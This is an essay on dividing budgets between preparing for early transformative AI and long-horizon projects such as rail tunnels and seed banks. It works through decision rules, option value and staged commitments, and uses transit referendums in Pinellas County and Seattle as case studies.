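The same Forethought note describes the world at three possible dates for the full automation of AI research, which the note predicts will lead to transformative AI. If it happens by the end of 2027, the world looks much like today's. By 2035, AI at least as capable as today's has had a decade to spread. Governments and companies are used to it, but there have also been years of AI-generated propaganda, and the risk of engineered pandemics is greater. America probably still leads in AI, perhaps with different companies or a government project in front, and there may have been a short AI winter, a period when funding falls and progress slows.

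By 2045, AI would be deeply integrated into the economy, and China would be about as likely as America to be in the lead. One author guesses that China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country would be 10 percent if automation came in 2027, 30 percent if it came in 2035, and 50 percent if it came in 2045. These numbers are rough, but the upward trend seems right, since by 2045 China would have had two more decades to build its own chip industry.

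The final acceleration would probably also be slower. AI can improve through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these and likely to be the first that AI automates. If automated research still hasn't arrived by 2045, improvements must have been harder to find than people expected, and they would probably stay hard to find.

If a late arrival is gentler, more of a long-horizon project's benefit should survive it, so retained value (r) can vary with the arrival date. In the earlier worked example, keeping r at 0 for arrival in 2030 but raising it to 0.3 for 2040 and 0.5 for 2060 increases the project's value from 8.0 units to 10.2. Nearly all of the gain comes from the 2040 arrival, because a project that ends in 2061 has few benefits left by 2060.

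Toby Ord sketches a more turbulent 2035 in his Forethought essay on broad timelines. A bubble may have burst and ruined today's leading AI companies, and American export controls may have backfired by giving China thirteen years of incentive to make its own chips. China may have invaded Taiwan. Unemployment may be above 10 percent, and public feeling about AI may be strong enough to allow laws that are unthinkable now. People who warned about AI may have lost credibility because so many years passed without the transformation they described.

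His unemployment figure is much higher than in Slow Burn, where few people lose their jobs. High unemployment would raise welfare spending and cut income-tax revenue, possibly years before transformative AI made anyone rich. Ord advises being less keen on plans tailored to the details of today's world, which is sensible whichever sketch proves closer to the truth.

### What forecasters expect if progress is slow

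The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey designed to compare such worlds. Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the institute asked its panel to forecast health, economic growth, life satisfaction and the value people place on AI, assuming first one level of AI progress by 2030 and then another. This separates beliefs about the speed of AI progress from beliefs about its effects.

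Advanced economies have grown by about 2 percent a year for two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects them to grow by 5 percent in 2050. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4 percent in 2025, and in the same scenario the median expert expects them to grow by close to 6 percent, roughly their growth rate in the 2000s. These forecasts are highly uncertain, and the median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent in advanced economies and 11 percent in developing ones.

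Some panellists thought that AI would block the usual way out of poverty, in which workers move into more productive jobs, and that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries. If they are right, the late arrival of transformative AI would leave that path open for longer, which would make ports, power supplies and basic schooling in poor countries worth more.

Karger and colleagues' earlier survey about the American economy is more useful for slow progress. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the median economist's forecasts of annual growth by 2050: 2 percent after slow AI progress, 2.8 percent after moderate progress and 3.5 percent after rapid progress. If growth ran at the slow rate from now on, the economy would be about 61 percent bigger in 2050, and at the moderate rate about 94 percent bigger. Moderate progress, which falls well short of transformative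 AI, could therefore make the American economy about a fifth bigger than slow progress would.

"Slow" is a questionable label, though. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the survey in which the institute first used these scenarios. A critic objected that even the slowest scenario was very fast. In it, AI could by 2030 do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and could plan and book a family holiday. Respondents had no option for less progress. A co-author replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

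The institute corrected a related error in its wording after critics pointed out that it had presented the share of panellists expected to choose each scenario as the probability of that scenario. But the slow-progress scenario seems to have stayed the same. In Karger and colleagues' March 2026 version, AI still does half of day-long freelance software jobs, and in the round that ended in June, the institute still described AI under slow progress as merely a capable assistant.

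AI has since overtaken parts of the slow scenario. By February 2026 it could complete twelve-hour software tasks about half the time on METR's measure, although those tasks are tidier than most freelance work. The scenario also has people making nearly all scientific breakthroughs, which stopped being true of mathematics this autumn. Transformative AI could arrive late even without slow progress by 2030, because AI could reach the moderate scenario by then and still not transform the world until 2045. The economists' 2.8 percent is probably a better starting point than their 2 percent for a planner estimating growth in a world where transformative AI is late.

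## Dividing a budget when the probabilities are disputed

Two members of a grant committee might put the chance of a late arrival at 10 percent and 65 percent, and both could cite a respectable forecast. The committee still has to divide this year's money. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to do this, which differ in how much the members must agree on first.

The procedures start with the same steps, which the economist Manski (2026) describes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. The decision maker lists the options and the possible worlds, then estimates how much good each option would do in each world. An option is dominated, and drops out, if another option does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. The procedures differ in how they choose among the remaining options.

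### Expected value with diminishing returns

Suppose AI arrives either early or late, and a foundation puts a share x of its budget into long-horizon work and the rest into preparing for an early arrival. The budget does 100√(1−x) units of good if AI is early and 60√x if it is late. Assuming that each kind of work does no good in the other case exaggerates the harm from a wrong guess but keeps the arithmetic simple. The square roots represent diminishing returns. A foundation takes its best opportunities first, so four times the money does only twice the good.

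Call the probability of a late arrival p. Expected value is highest at the split where moving another dollar in either direction gains nothing, which happens when

x / (1 − x) = (0.6 × p / (1 − p))²

With p at 0.2, the long-horizon share is about 2 percent. At 0.5 it is 26 percent, and at 0.7 it is 66 percent.

The foundation spreads its money in all three cases, even though the calculation includes no risk aversion. Moving the first 1 percent of the budget into long-horizon work gains 6 units if AI is late and loses only half a unit if AI is early, so the move is worthwhile even when an early arrival is four times as likely. In the earlier example of a quick project and a slow one, the quick project took the whole budget only because its second million did as much good as its first. A funder who is running out of good grants in one area has a reason besides hedging to fund the other.

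But the committee can't settle its argument by calculating expected value. The member at 10 percent wants less than half a percent of the budget in long-horizon work, and the member at 65 percent wants 55 percent. They could average their probabilities, but the average would depend on who happened to be on the committee, which was also a problem with Ord's mixture of forecasts.

### Rules that need no probabilities

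Under maximin, the foundation picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The statistician Abraham Wald thought this reasonable when nobody knows the probabilities. Here the foundation sets x at 74 percent, which yields about 51 units in either world.

That is an odd answer, because most of the money goes to the world where it does less good. If the early stakes rise tenfold, so that the budget could do 1,000 units of good in the early world, maximin gives the late world an even larger share, 99.6 percent. The answer also depends on how well off each world is before anyone spends anything. If every outcome in the late world is 500 units better, because people there are safe whatever the foundation does, maximin switches the entire budget to the early world. Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, called the rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making*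 (2019) recounts Savage's complaint that following the rule can mean behaving as if one were completely ignorant, however much evidence one gathers.

Minimax regret, which goes back to the same 1951 paper and which Manski has championed since the early 2000s, compares each outcome with the best that was possible in that world. The foundation would proceed as follows:

1. Find the best possible result in each world. That is 100 units if AI is early (with x at 0) and 60 if it is late (with x at 1).
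2. For a given split, subtract what it yields in each world from the best possible result. The regrets are 100 − 100√(1−x) if AI is early and 60 − 60√x if it is late.
3. Note the larger of the two.
4. Choose the split for which that larger regret is smallest.

Raising x increases the early regret and reduces the late one, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens when x is about 40 percent, where both are about 22 units. The committee members can accept this result without agreeing on p, because the calculation doesn't use p.

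| Rule | Long-horizon share | Yield if early | Yield if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, p = 0.2 | 2% | 99 | 9 | 51 |
| Expected value, p = 0.5 | 26% | 86 | 31 | 29 |
| Expected value, p = 0.7 | 66% | 58 | 49 | 42 |
| Maximin | 74% | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| Minimax regret | 40% | 78 | 38 | 22 |

The foundation's loss from the 40 percent split depends on p, which the rule leaves out. If p is 0.5, the foundation gives up about 1 percent of the expected good, which is a small loss in exchange for insurance. If p is 0.2, it gives up 14 percent. Someone maximising expected value would choose the same split only if they gave a late arrival a 57 percent chance, so a committee whose members all put the chance far below that is giving up a lot of expected good for insurance.

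Minimax regret also spreads money when returns don't diminish. If the yields are 100(1−x) and 60x, maximizing expected value puts everything into one kind of work, switching from early to late when p passes 62.5 percent. Minimax regret puts 37.5 percent into long-horizon work, because Manski's formula gives each option a share proportional to the most that could be lost by not funding it, and 60 ÷ (60 + 100) is 0.375. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that the rule always splits between two options when the decision maker doesn't know which is better. Here splitting lowers the largest regret from 60 units to 37.5.

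Manski's own example is a planner who can't tell which of two medical treatments works better, and so gives each to some of the patients. Some patients will certainly get the worse treatment, but there is no chance that all of them will. In 2021 he and two colleagues applied the rule to climate policy, where several dozen groups run models that nobody can reliably rank. They treated each model as possibly correct, instead of averaging them into one projection, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Forecasts of AI's arrival are similarly hard to rank, with even less of a track record to judge them by.

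### Stakes, worlds and options

Leaving out probabilities makes the other inputs more important. Suppose the committee decides that preparing for an early arrival matters ten times as much as it first thought, so that the yield is 1,000√(1−x). The minimax-regret share for long-horizon work then falls from 40 percent to about 8 percent. People who disagree about the date often disagree about the stakes too, especially about whether early AI might kill everyone, so the committee may only have replaced one dispute with another. Still, 8 percent is far more than the roughly 0.4 percent that long-horizon work would get from maximizing expected value with these stakes and p at 0.5.

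The list of worlds matters in the same way. Adding a third world, in which AI never arrives and long-horizon work yields 120√x because it has longer to pay off, raises the share from 40 to 54 percent, even if everyone agrees that this world has one chance in a thousand. Manski says the list should rest on plausible theory and available data, which is sensible but leaves a good deal of room for argument about what to include.

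This is why minimax regret is often criticized as extremely averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty to which people can't attach probabilities. The rule may sacrifice a lot of likely good to guard against a bad case that almost nobody expects. *Maximin Safety* (2015), a paper on a related rule, lists aversion to ambiguity among the properties that minimax regret shares with maximin. Another problem is that the simple form of the rule ignores most news about arrival dates. METR's findings at Anthropic made a late arrival less likely but didn't rule it out, so both worlds stay on the list and x stays at 40 percent.

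One reply is to use whatever the committee does agree on. *Econometrics For Decision Making* describes a hybrid rule, in which the decision maker sets a lower and an upper limit on each probability and then minimises the largest average regret within those limits. In the two-world example, the foundation would act as if p were the permitted value closest to 57 percent. After allowing for this autumn's evidence, the earlier estimates of a late arrival ran from 17 to 48 percent, so the foundation would act on 48 percent and put 23 percent of its budget into long-horizon work. If it maximised expected value instead, it would allocate between 1.5 and 23 percent, depending on whose estimate it used.

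The hybrid is probably the best version of the rule for arrival dates, because hardly anyone is completely ignorant about them and new evidence can change the limits. It is still cautious, since in this example the foundation acts on the highest chance of a late arrival that the committee allows.

The best-known objection is that adding an option the foundation would reject can change how it divides its budget. Suppose it could also fund a single project that would take the whole budget and yield 130 units if AI is early and nothing if it is late. The project has a regret of 60 in the late world, so the foundation turns it down. But adding the project raises the best possible result in the early world from 100 to 130, which increases the early regret of every other option. The long-horizon share that minimises the largest regret therefore falls from 40 percent to 14 percent.

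The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious fault in 1954, because an option that nobody takes shouldn't affect the choice among the rest, a principle economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is cheapest in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitably designed alternative. An official who wanted a particular answer might therefore get it by adding a proposal that no one intends to adopt.

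However, adding a plainly inferior option changes nothing, because a new option can alter anyone's regret only if it is strictly the best in some world. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds its version of minimax regret on this weaker form of independence. Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that nobody can judge a decision rule by such axioms without looking at the context. Manski replies that a violation matters only if it makes people worse off, and that when minimax regret selects a single option, that option is never dominated.

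These replies address the charge of irrationality better than the risk of manipulation. A committee can reduce that risk by fixing its list of options before anyone calculates, then checking whether the result changes when it removes those it would never choose.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) uses minimax regret to study how a regulator should split an AI lab's computing power among research that makes AI more capable, safety research and paying customers. The regulator must commit to fixed shares before learning how safety research works, and considers 13 possibilities. For each set of shares, regret is the amount by which the chance of catastrophe exceeds what a regulator who knew how safety research works could have achieved.

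The regulator's ignorance leads to less than 0.3 percentage points of regret if safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, and up to 5.9 points in the main case if it does. The uncertainty in Gan's model is about safety technology, not arrival dates, since the main case assumes an 18-month run from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. If AI remains dangerous after that run ends, the chosen shares still leave a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Their regret is small only because none of the other shares considered would have done much better.

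### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision-making, a method developed at the research organisation RAND, starts from a plan instead of a forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps. The people involved first agree on their goals, the main uncertainties and the options. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time. Next they look for the combinations of conditions under which the plan fails. Finally, everyone weighs each way of preventing those failures against its cost, and the cycle repeats until they settle on a plan.

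A Southern California water agency tried this in 2007. Its existing plan relied on 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases running to 2030. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. Most of these failures required a combination of at least 10 percent less rain and snow, less water seeping into the ground, and worse effects on imported water than the agency expected.

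RAND then tested a version that kept the same first steps but had the agency compare supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set threshold. Failures dropped to about 30. The agency eventually chose this version and added some recycling and water storage. The final plan failed in 25 cases, and even ratepayers who doubted climate change supported it.

The method can also show that a confident prediction depends on a single assumption. When Congress was considering renewing federal terrorism insurance in 2007, two government agencies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that only the chance of a large attack and the amount Congress would pay the uninsured made much difference. Almost any other assumption about those payments reversed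 the agencies' conclusion. A ministry that plans around one median arrival date could be making a similar mistake.

The invented foundation can compare two splits by finding the probability at which one becomes better than the other. A 25 percent long-horizon share has a higher expected value than a 2 percent share if p is above about 37 percent. If those are the only two proposals, committee members who put p at 40 and 65 percent can stop arguing about the date, because both estimates favor the 25 percent share. Members at 10 and 65 percent still disagree about which share is better, but they know they only need to settle whether p is above about 37 percent.

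Robust decision-making still depends on judgment, particularly about what counts as acceptable. If the foundation wants at least half of the best possible result in each world, any long-horizon share from 25 to 75 percent works. If it wants 70 percent of the best possible result, the range shrinks to between 49 and 51 percent. Counting failures also gives every case the same weight, which is an implicit probability judgment. The method's advantage over the other rules is that it helps people improve their options. Adding regular reviews to the water agency's initial fixed plan cut the number of failures by about three-quarters.

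### The asymmetry of costs

Governments often hear that they should prepare for early AI whatever the odds, because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues consider both outcomes in their 2026 RAND report. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and better-organised countries might pull ahead. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will only have acquired testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring earlier than it had to, and all of these are useful anyway.

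On the other side, money spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present problems. Premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear. The argument for precaution also has no clear limit, because a small chance of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of it.

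The asymmetry argument is close to an informal version of minimax regret. It compares how bad each mistake would be, with little account of how likely each one is, so it depends heavily on what "preparing" means. The regret from preparing too early is small if a government hired some evaluators it didn't yet need, but much larger if it abandoned a pension reform to prepare and transformative AI then took until 2050.

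Sarma and colleagues try to avoid the choice by sorting policies according to how much they depend on the date. Some policies, such as building technical expertise in government, testing AI systems, tracking progress and setting up forums for international coordination, are worth having whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others make sense only if AI arrives early, such as strict near-term safety requirements, or only if it arrives later, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs. Governments should say openly which assumption such a policy relies on, and revisit it as evidence comes in.

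The report also bases the timing of different policies on different kinds of evidence. Security measures should be based on what AI systems can demonstrably do and on the shorter of the plausible timelines. Labour policy can respond to changes in jobs and wages, although governments have to build the retraining schemes and set aside the money years in advance. Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever people believe about when transformative AI will arrive.

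That last recommendation is too strong. The report concedes that many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time if AI arrives within a few years. The value of a research programme that takes fifteen years to produce results depends on the arrival date as much as a railway's does.

It is also unclear how well the water agency's approach of monitoring and adjusting would work here. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect a long wait should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating these thresholds as automatic triggers, because policy has changed little even though AI has already passed many that once seemed remarkable. The water agency could commit in advance because a gap between supply and demand has obvious remedies, but it is much less obvious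 what a transport ministry should do on learning that AI can finish a month-long programming project.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but become much better at regulating in case they need to. The argument assumes that transformative AI could well arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it, that governments will have to oversee it eventually, and that competent institutions take years to build.

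Most of their proposals concern information and staff. AI companies would report to the government on their most advanced systems, and the law would protect employees who disclose dangers. Governments would test AI systems themselves, help companies guard against theft and hire more experts than they currently need. The burden on companies could be very light. An abandoned American rule would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months.

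Winter and Bullock also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions quickly. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should devote almost unlimited money and effort to this capacity. In their view, even a 5 percent chance of improving the arrival of transformative AI would repay the cost a thousand times over. Because the stakes are so large, this expected-value argument would justify nearly any spending that might help, which is the flaw Sarma and colleagues identified. A government can't use it to choose between two such measures. It also ignores diminishing returns, since another million dollars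 does little for an agency that already has all the experts it can recruit. Winter and Bullock do limit the powers they propose, leaving out broader emergency powers because governments could abuse them.

They also accept that most of these measures would be redundant if progress stalled and transformative AI were clearly not coming soon. Their proposal is therefore a hedge against early arrival, and Ord also recommends that governments hedge this way. Doing so gives governments no reason to cancel their railways. Evaluators and reporting rules are cheap compared with infrastructure, so most governments could afford both.

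## Which long-horizon investments can wait and which cannot

The foundation in the last section had to divide its whole budget at once, but most funders can put off a decision. For some investments, waiting is better than either funding them now or giving up on them. A city that doesn't dig a tunnel this year can usually still dig one in 2035, but if a crop variety dies out this year, nobody will be able to collect its seeds then.

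### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the case for waiting in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied when a society should develop land if it doesn't yet know what the land is worth in its natural state. If it waits, it can still develop the land once it knows more, but it can't undo development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

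The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives a simple numerical example. A government leaves a forest standing for now. Farming the land later would be worth 140. Keeping the forest would be worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information, but only 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. A government that promised today to keep the forest forever would get 320 or 60. One that waits to find out gets 320 or 140, so waiting gains 80 if the forest is ordinary. In this example, waiting also beats clearing the forest at once.

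Economists call this gain option value. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies deciding whether to build factories. A company that commits money it can't get back loses the chance to wait for better information, and they counted that loss as part of the cost of investing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the theory about land and the theory about factories are mathematically equivalent. In both, waiting is valuable only if the decision maker learns something from it and can still act afterwards. Under the rule in Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, an investor should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the new information is worth.

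Suppose a project costs 100 and yields 250 if transformative AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. A funder can invest now or wait until the timing is clear, but waiting destroys a share d of the benefit.

Value of investing now = 0.5 × 250 − 100 = 25

Value of waiting = 0.5 × (250(1 − d) − 100)

If waiting destroys nothing, it is worth 75, which is 50 more than investing now, because the funder has a one-half chance of saving the 100 that an early arrival would have wasted. If d is 40 percent, waiting is worth 25, the same as investing now. Above 40 percent, investing now is better, and above 60 percent, a funder who has waited won't find the project worth building.

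The break-even value of d depends on the probability of a late arrival. If that probability is 80 percent, waiting is better only if d is below 10 percent. If it is 17 percent, the lowest of the earlier estimates that account for this autumn's evidence, investing now loses 57.5 on average. The option to invest later is still worth up to 25.5, so a funder who expects early AI has reason to turn the project down for now but keep the plans.

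Retained value matters even more. If the project would still yield 50 after an early arrival, investing now is worth 50 and the break-even point falls from 40 to 20 percent. If it would yield 100 or more, it covers its cost in either world, so waiting for news is pointless because the news couldn't change the decision. Being able to sell the asset for 50 has the same effect as a yield of 50, so buying buses requires less caution than digging a tunnel.

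There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, however, the chance to learn about the plan for another year was worth more than 75 percent of what people would pay for the improvement.

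### When doing nothing is irreversible

The irreversible step considered so far is spending the money. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, and in those cases the same reasoning favours acting early.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) models a policy that costs $2 billion, which society can't recover, and ends emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, but in ten years that harm will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. If 2 percent of the pollutant breaks down each year, an ordinary cost-benefit calculation shows a net gain of $500 million from adopting the policy now, but it is $87 million better to wait ten years and adopt it only if the harm is high. If only 1 percent breaks down each year, adopting the policy now is better by $162 million.

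Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting. If the harm will be either $0 or $40, waiting is $341 million better even with the slower breakdown. Pindyck points out that when the average harm stays the same, only the low-harm outcome affects the value of waiting, because that is the outcome in which society would regret having paid. For a long-horizon project, the corresponding outcome is early AI, so the gain from waiting is the money the funder would otherwise have wasted if AI came early, however good the project would be if AI came late.

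Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, use the example of a lake that sewage is filling with nutrients. If the inflow stops soon enough, the trout recover, though it may take many years. If it stops too late, a less desirable fish may have taken their place, and the trout may never return, even in clean water. A town that controls its sewage can go back to polluting if it learns that the trout were safe, but it can't undo their loss if it does nothing. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to act now, since it generally favours whichever choice leaves more options open, though a treatment plant also costs money that the town won't get back.

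### Four tests of whether an investment is time-critical

To decide whether a project can wait, a funder has to estimate d. Four things tend to make it large.

Some investments cannot wait because the chance to make them passes. A child is seven for only a year, and a plant species cannot be saved once it is extinct. Others cannot wait because the damage accumulates. Each year's carbon emissions, for example, add to what is already in the air.

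Delay does more harm to projects with long lead times, because even a late arrival of AI limits how long a project can provide benefits. Suppose AI arrives in 2050 and makes two projects worthless. The first takes five years to build, so it provides eighteen years of benefits if it starts in 2027 and ten if it starts in 2035, a loss of 44 percent. The second takes fifteen years to build, so it provides eight years of benefits if it starts in 2027 and none if it starts in 2035.

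Forethought's research note on leverage gives the example of candidates for junior political office, who may need many years to reach more influential posts, so supporting them is worth more if AI is late. The note adds that funders can't postpone all such work without loss. Growth makes the loss from delay larger. The note puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, at 10 to 25 percent a year. If a new community grew at that rate whenever it started, a five-year delay would make it 38 to 67 percent smaller at any later date. That is close to or above the break-even point in the example.

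The last test is whether capacity decays once funding stops. A research group that loses its grant for five years can't simply resume, because its members will have found other jobs and nobody will have trained their successors.

The table applies the tests to eight investments. The answers are rough judgements, and local circumstances could change several of them.

| Investment | Window closes | Damage accumulates | Long lead time | Capacity decays | Can it wait? |
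|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed bank | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Protecting an old forest | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A child's schooling | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | Somewhat | No |
| Cutting carbon emissions | No | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Mostly not |
| Existing research group | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Candidates for junior office | At each election | No | Yes | No | Not for long |
| Rail tunnel | If others build on the route | No | Yes | Somewhat | Digging can, securing the route may not |
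| Endowment | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A seed bank is urgent because farmers stop growing old varieties and stored seeds slowly die unless someone regrows them. It is less clear whether the tunnel is urgent. It takes a long time to build, and engineering teams disperse between projects. But if nobody is about to build on the route, the tunnel can still be built later, and the main loss from waiting is a few years of journeys.

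An endowment, a fund that an institution invests so it can spend the returns, is the easiest investment to postpone, although starting later means less growth. A funder could also hold an endowment while it decides about the tunnel, because the money stays available for other uses unless the donor has tied it to one purpose.

These tests only show how much would be lost by delaying an investment, not whether the investment is worth making. Even a badly run research group deteriorates when its funding stops, but that isn't a reason to keep funding it.

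### If the uncertainty doesn't clear

The invented example assumes that the date becomes clear while there is still time to act. Toby Ord doubts this, writing in his Forethought essay that the uncertainty is "very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us", when only knee-jerk responses will be possible. He compares a government that carries on as usual to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't.

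Ord is mainly warning governments not to delay their preparations for AI, but his point also weakens the case for postponing a railway. A breakthrough could reveal within weeks that AI is arriving early, but someone who wants to be certain that it won't arrive by 2040 has to wait until the end of 2040, fourteen years from now. A project that loses 4 percent of its remaining value with each year of delay will have lost about 44 percent by then, just past the break-even point. At 10 percent a year, it would pass that point in less than five years.

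However, a funder can act on partial evidence. In most models of option value, all the uncertainty disappears at once, but Fisher and Hanemann assume that the decision maker learns a little in each period. They suggest watching a lake's algae as a leading indicator, because large fish respond much more slowly. Planners can similarly track AI's progress on long tasks, the share of AI research done by AI, and the growth of computing power. METR's findings at Anthropic changed forecasts within days, though they didn't settle when transformative AI will arrive.

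Each year that passes without transformative AI is also evidence that it will arrive late. Suppose a funder gives a 50 percent chance to arrival by the end of 2040, spread evenly over the next fourteen years. If AI hasn't arrived after seven years, the chance of a late arrival has risen from 50 to 67 percent. According to Forethought's note, acceleration would be slower if AI arrived late. This would give governments more warning, but it would be little help to a funder deciding in 2030 whether to start a fifteen-year project.

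Partial signals are worth less than certainty, and the example can show by how much. Suppose the funder waits for evidence that points to the right world three times out of four, and invests only if it points to a late arrival. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × (0.75 × 250(1 − d) − 100)

The break-even point falls from 40 percent to 20 percent. If the evidence is right only 60 percent of the time, waiting can't beat investing now, even if a project loses nothing from delay. So I think Ord's objection rules out long waits for certainty, but not waits of a few years for projects that lose little from delay.

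### Staged commitments

A funder can often divide a project into stages, paying now for the cheap parts that can't easily wait and leaving the expensive part until later. A city that might want a tunnel can buy the land before anyone builds on it, so that the tunnel remains possible. Finishing the designs and getting permits early lets construction start sooner if the city decides to build. A pilot of a new service keeps a team together and shows whether the idea works, which the city wouldn't learn by waiting.

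Suppose postponing the whole project in the example would halve its benefit. Spending 10 of the 100 now reduces that loss to 20 percent, and the funder pays the other 90 only if it goes ahead. The last column assumes evidence that is right three times out of four.

| Choice | Value if the date becomes clear | Value with partial signals |
|---|---|---|
| Invest 100 now | 25 | 25 |
| Postpone everything | 12.5 | 0 |
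| Spend 10 now, 90 later | 45 | 20 |

Staging is by far the best choice if the date becomes clear. With partial signals, it is far better than postponing everything but slightly worse than investing now. Staging beats investing now only if the evidence is right more than 80 percent of the time. If the funder could recover the first 10 by reselling the land after deciding not to build, staging would match investing now at 75 percent. Land is therefore often a better first stage than designs, which nobody else is likely to buy.

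Early stages also lose value if the next one starts too late. Permits expire, designs go out of date and pilot staff leave, so the city may have to pay for some of the work again. A half-started project also attracts supporters who will resist cancelling it, so paying for the first stage can commit the city to the whole project. A city can make cancellation easier by announcing a review date and saying what evidence would count against building.

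Only some long-horizon investments can start small and expand later. A funder can keep a small core of a research group and add to it later, and a seed bank can collect the most threatened varieties first. But a school can't teach a seven-year-old a tenth of the curriculum and wait until 2035 to decide on the rest.

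## Public transit and the promise of self-driving cars

American voters have already had to decide whether to pay for railways that a new technology might replace. Since 2014, opponents of new rail lines have argued that self-driving cars would make the lines obsolete, perhaps before they opened. This argument has the same form as the case against long-horizon investments, though self-driving cars are a much narrower technology than transformative AI. We can now compare the argument with twelve years of results.

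### Pinellas County, 2014

Pinellas County, Florida, voted in November 2014 on a plan to expand its bus service and build a 24-mile light rail line between St Petersburg and Clearwater. Construction would cost $2.2 billion, including $1.6 billion for the railway, and trains would start running in 2024 at the earliest (Fabrizio, 2014, *Fact, fiction fly as Greenlight Pinellas transit debate hits stretch run*). A one-cent sales tax would raise $130 million a year and replace a property tax that raised $30 million.

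Jeff Brandes, a Republican state senator who had introduced Florida's law on testing driverless cars, said the planners were "designing the pony express in the world of the telegraph." Morris, in *Are Trains and Self-Driving Cars Headed for a (Political) Collision?*, also quotes his forecast that technology would transform mass transit within 15 or 20 years, just as the railway was opening. But that meant 2029 to 2034, so the trains could have run for five to ten years first. He preferred rapid buses, which need less construction.

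Voters rejected the plan by 62 percent to 38. Driverless cars probably had little to do with it. Morris thought they mattered far less than the sales tax, and in a poll of 400 voters just after the election, no other reason for voting no came close to the tax, according to SaintPetersBlog's *Epilogue*. The business group that paid for the poll had campaigned for the plan and hoped to try again, so it may have welcomed the finding that the railway wasn't the problem.

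But nearby results support the poll. Plan Hillsborough, a neighbouring county's planning agency, recorded that Polk County rejected a sales tax for roads and buses by 72 percent to 28 on the same day. Alachua County rejected one for roads, buses and cycling by 60 to 40. Self-driving cars need roads, so Brandes's argument doesn't explain those votes.

### Seattle, 2016

Two years later Sound Transit, which runs trains and buses around Seattle, asked voters to approve a $54 billion programme called ST3. Over 25 years it would extend light rail north to Everett and south to Tacoma, and add lines to the Seattle neighbourhoods of Ballard and West Seattle.

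Bryan Mistele, chief executive of the traffic-data company Inrix, argued in the *Seattle Times* that ST3 would be largely obsolete before it was complete. Seattle Weekly's *Assphalt* summarises his argument that self-driving cars would travel closer together and park more efficiently, and that nobody could know how people would get around in 2040. The official No campaign made a similar argument about Uber. Sound Transit's spokesman replied that cars driving away empty after dropping people off could easily cancel any gain in road space.

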